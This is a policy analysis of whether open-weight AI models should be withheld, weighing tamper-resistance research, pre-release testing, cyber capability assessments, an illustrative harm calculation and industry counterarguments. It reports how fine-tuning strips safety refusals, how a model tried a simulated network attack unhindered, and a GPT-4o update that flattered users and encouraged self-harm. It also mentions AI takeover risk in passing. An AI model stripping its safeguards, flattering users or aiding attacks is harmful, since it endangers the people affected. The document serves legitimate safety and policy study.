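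In September 2025, between the two editions, Bengio co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. According to the summary on his page at the research organisation FAR.AI, the paper identifies 16 unsolved technical problems, from the choice of training data to monitoring after release. It treats the safety of open-weight models as something researchers can improve, and argues that this will require more openness, with developers sharing research methods and evaluations as well as weights.

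## Whether irreversibility is a reason to withhold weights

Publishing a novel is irreversible too, but nobody thinks that a reason to keep it in a drawer. The fact that nobody can recall a model's weights counts against publishing them only if the developer might later want them back. Put together, the case that Hinton, Bengio and other advocates make runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the public has downloaded them.
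2. The model's safeguards do not reliably survive release.
3. People may discover dangerous capabilities only after release.
4. Waiting keeps the choice open at an acceptable cost.

Conclusion: developers should withhold the weights of their most capable models until there is good evidence that publishing them is safe.

The first premise is settled, but it supports withholding weights only in combination with the others. If safeguards held, a dangerous model would still refuse to help a criminal who had a copy. If tests before release found every danger, a developer could withhold the dangerous models, publish the rest, and have no reason to recall any of them.

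The last premise rests on the fact that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never withdraw them once they are public. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this asymmetry a defining feature of the problem. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the weights of its GLM models, so opponents of open release aren't the only ones who make this point.

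### Whether safeguards survive release

A determined user can remove a model's trained refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. For every model, including the five with extra defences, at least one attack raised this score above 0.74 while lowering the model's score on a general test of ability by no more than a tenth. The models were small, with at most 8 billion weights, and a high score means that an answer was specific and convincing, not that it would work in practice.

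Filtering the training data is more promising, because a user who wants the missing knowledge has to teach it to the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them without texts on biology relevant to weapons. Their strict filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjusting the weights) of fine-tuning on the missing material. This was more than ten times better than defences added after training, and the models were no worse at unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

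OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It roughly halved several biology datasets, but *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) found that the larger model was about as good at biology as its general ability would suggest. Halving some of the data is much milder than removing a subject, so this doesn't refute the earlier result.

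In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged filtering more directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They re-tested O'Brien's own models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear or reverse, depending on a technical choice unrelated to what the models had learned. In one comparison, the filtered model scored 69.3% on the questions used in fine-tuning and the unfiltered model 68.9%. On new questions, the filtered model still trailed, 54% to 60%. The re-test was also small, with three runs of 293 steps each, so it casts doubt on filtering as a lasting barrier but does not show that filtering is useless.

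In November, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported a stronger method, which suppresses the unwanted knowledge during training. Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, and restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. Their model had only 1 billion weights, and the result would have to hold up in a re-test like Rosati's before a leading developer could rely on it.

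Supporters of open release can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful, as long as removing it takes a lot of work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Bengio co-wrote, accepts that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard and aims only to make this onerous. But as Tse and colleagues point out, a professional team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for people who could never have done it themselves. Casper and colleagues say that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the most capable attacker who is willing to share the result, which is much harder than withstanding the average one.

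Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. And some leading open models put up little resistance even before anyone tampers with them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that safeguards barely got in the way, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

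### What tests before release can miss

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have done this with the larger gpt-oss model, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

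That was a flaw in behaviour, but dangerous abilities are also hard to rule out. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

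A developer can reduce this uncertainty by attacking its own model before publishing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. On one set of written biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts, so testing only the release version would have been badly misleading.

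The fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. The fine-tuned model was much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On most biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss, although the fine-tuned version scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 in tests by the non-profit SecureBio. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached "High".

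This is probably the best answer to the worry about hidden dangers, and every developer of a highly capable open model should do something similar. But OpenAI was checking its own product and could use only methods available in 2025, while attackers can use later ones.

The GLM models show how quickly this can matter. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, in a post whose title included "Emergent Cyber Capabilities". noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a technical review, quotes the company's statement that both models share a base and that every gain came from further training. So anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could have trained a model that was better at hacking, if they could match Z.ai's skills, data and hardware. Very few criminals have those resources, but a state might.

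Most open-weight developers can also take reassurance from trailing the best closed models. GLM-5.2 was about as good at AISI's shorter hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. By then many people had used a model of that ability, and its worst unexpected dangers might already have been discovered. The closed model is an imperfect trial run, because Anthropic could monitor its users and block some of them. The worry about hidden dangers is therefore strongest for an open-weight model that matches or overtakes the best closed ones, since nobody has experience with its abilities.

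### An illustrative sum

A simple calculation shows how much losing the power of recall might cost. The numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that a model has a hidden danger, h the harm per month once people exploit it, D the number of months until the harm ends if the weights are public, and d the number if the developer can withdraw the model. The extra expected harm from losing recall is

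p × h × (D − d).

Suppose that p is 5% and h is 10 units. With public weights, the harm lasts 24 months, until defences catch up. With a closed model, the developer ends it after one month:

0.05 × 10 × (24 − 1) = 11.5 units.

Publishing would then make sense only if it brought more than 11.5 units of benefit over keeping the model closed.

Now suppose that a rival would publish an equally dangerous model in month 4 whatever the first developer did. The harm after that date would happen anyway, so the first developer is responsible only for the months before it:

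0.05 × 10 × (4 − 1) = 1.5 units.

This makes publishing look much more attractive, and the reasoning is sound if the rival will publish. But every developer can reason the same way. Each expects the others to publish, counts only 1.5 units against its own release, and publishes. Together they cause the full 11.5 units, 10 of which none of them counted. A regulator setting one rule for all of them would count those 10 units, which is a good argument for having a regulator decide, as Bengio proposes. A company that wants to publish also has a motive to believe that its rivals are about to publish.

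The formula suits harms that build up steadily, such as fraud or abusive images, where withdrawing a model early prevents most of the total. It suits a single catastrophe less well. If someone uses a model to start an epidemic, withdrawing it a month later achieves very little. What matters is the chance that somebody succeeds during the extra months. If that chance is 1% a month for a model with the hidden danger, it adds up over the 23 extra months to

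0.99¹ − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 20%.

Multiplying this by the 5% chance that the danger exists gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe. The expected harm may equal that of a moderate amount of fraud. But a developer can notice fraud and respond to it, whereas the catastrophe may come without warning.

### The cost of waiting

A rival in month 4 is plausible. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones in overall ability by an average of four months since January. In hacking, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, from October, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its hacking index. One company's restraint may therefore gain only about half a year, which AISI regards as time for defenders to prepare.

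The gap became a political issue on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 and said it rivalled the best American models. Shepard (2026) reported for Bloomberg, in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, that the announcement rattled investors and led policymakers in Washington to consider a crackdown on Chinese AI.

British and American government testers were less impressed by Kimi K3's hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights.

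The industry letter in support of open-weight models appeared eight days after the unveiling and is on Microsoft's website under the title *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. They accept the first premise, since they concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but they dispute the fourth.

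Their strongest argument is that waiting also does harm. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders are exposed while they wait for a comparable model. Closed models aren't safe by default either, because thieves can break into them and outsiders may not see when they fail. If most of the economy relies on a few of them, one failure can affect everybody. Businesses and universities also become dependent on a supplier and pay more. In AISI's tests, for example, on tasks that both models solved every time, the closed Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. The signatories also warn that if American companies hold back, innovation will move overseas.

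Much of the letter is right, but it is mainly an argument against prohibiting open weights, which few safety advocates want for ordinary models. OpenAI and Google both signed it, although they keep their strongest models closed. Someone could agree with nearly all of it and still think that the most capable models should be released only after a delay of several months.

The argument about defenders is harder to dismiss. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same systems could stop millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Both may be right,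 since a technology company with good engineers can quickly use a new model to defend itself, but most organisations are more like the hospital. Delaying the release of weights helps them if somebody uses the time to patch their software.

A company committed to open weights can still delay their release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. According to a framework that Z.AI co-wrote, the company cited the risk of misuse and gave vetted security partners a head start with the model. It then offered wider access through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

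Waiting could also slow safety research. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that publishing models that substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year on average, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The post still argues that the benefits are probably greater, because outside researchers could use the weights to study how to prevent an AI takeover, which it considers about 30% likely. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with smaller ones. If so, developers could provide much of the benefit by publishing only small models. The post also acknowledges that the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

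Concentrated power may be as hard to reverse as a release. A few companies with the only strong models could use their profits and political influence to protect their lead. A closed model can be opened at any time, but only if its owner agrees, and the owner has less reason to agree as the lead becomes more valuable. Holding back one model for six months would hardly create a monopoly, but a rule that let companies withhold every frontier model indefinitely might. The claim that waiting does little harm is therefore plausible for a delay that ends on a fixed date or when the model passes a test, but much weaker for a permanent ban.

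### What other advocates conclude

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, 2023) concludes that some highly capable models may be too risky to publish, and that their developers should consider staged release or controlled access for researchers instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, 2025) argues that governments should keep the weights of the most dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, as they try to do with the materials for weapons of mass destruction. Thinking Machines Lab proposes choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, with monitored APIs and hosted fine-tuning as steps toward publishing weights. A LessWrong writer wouldn't campaign for or against publishing models that help amateurs make biological weapons, but expects open release to become harmful once models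 can greatly speed up AI research or keep themselves running without human help.
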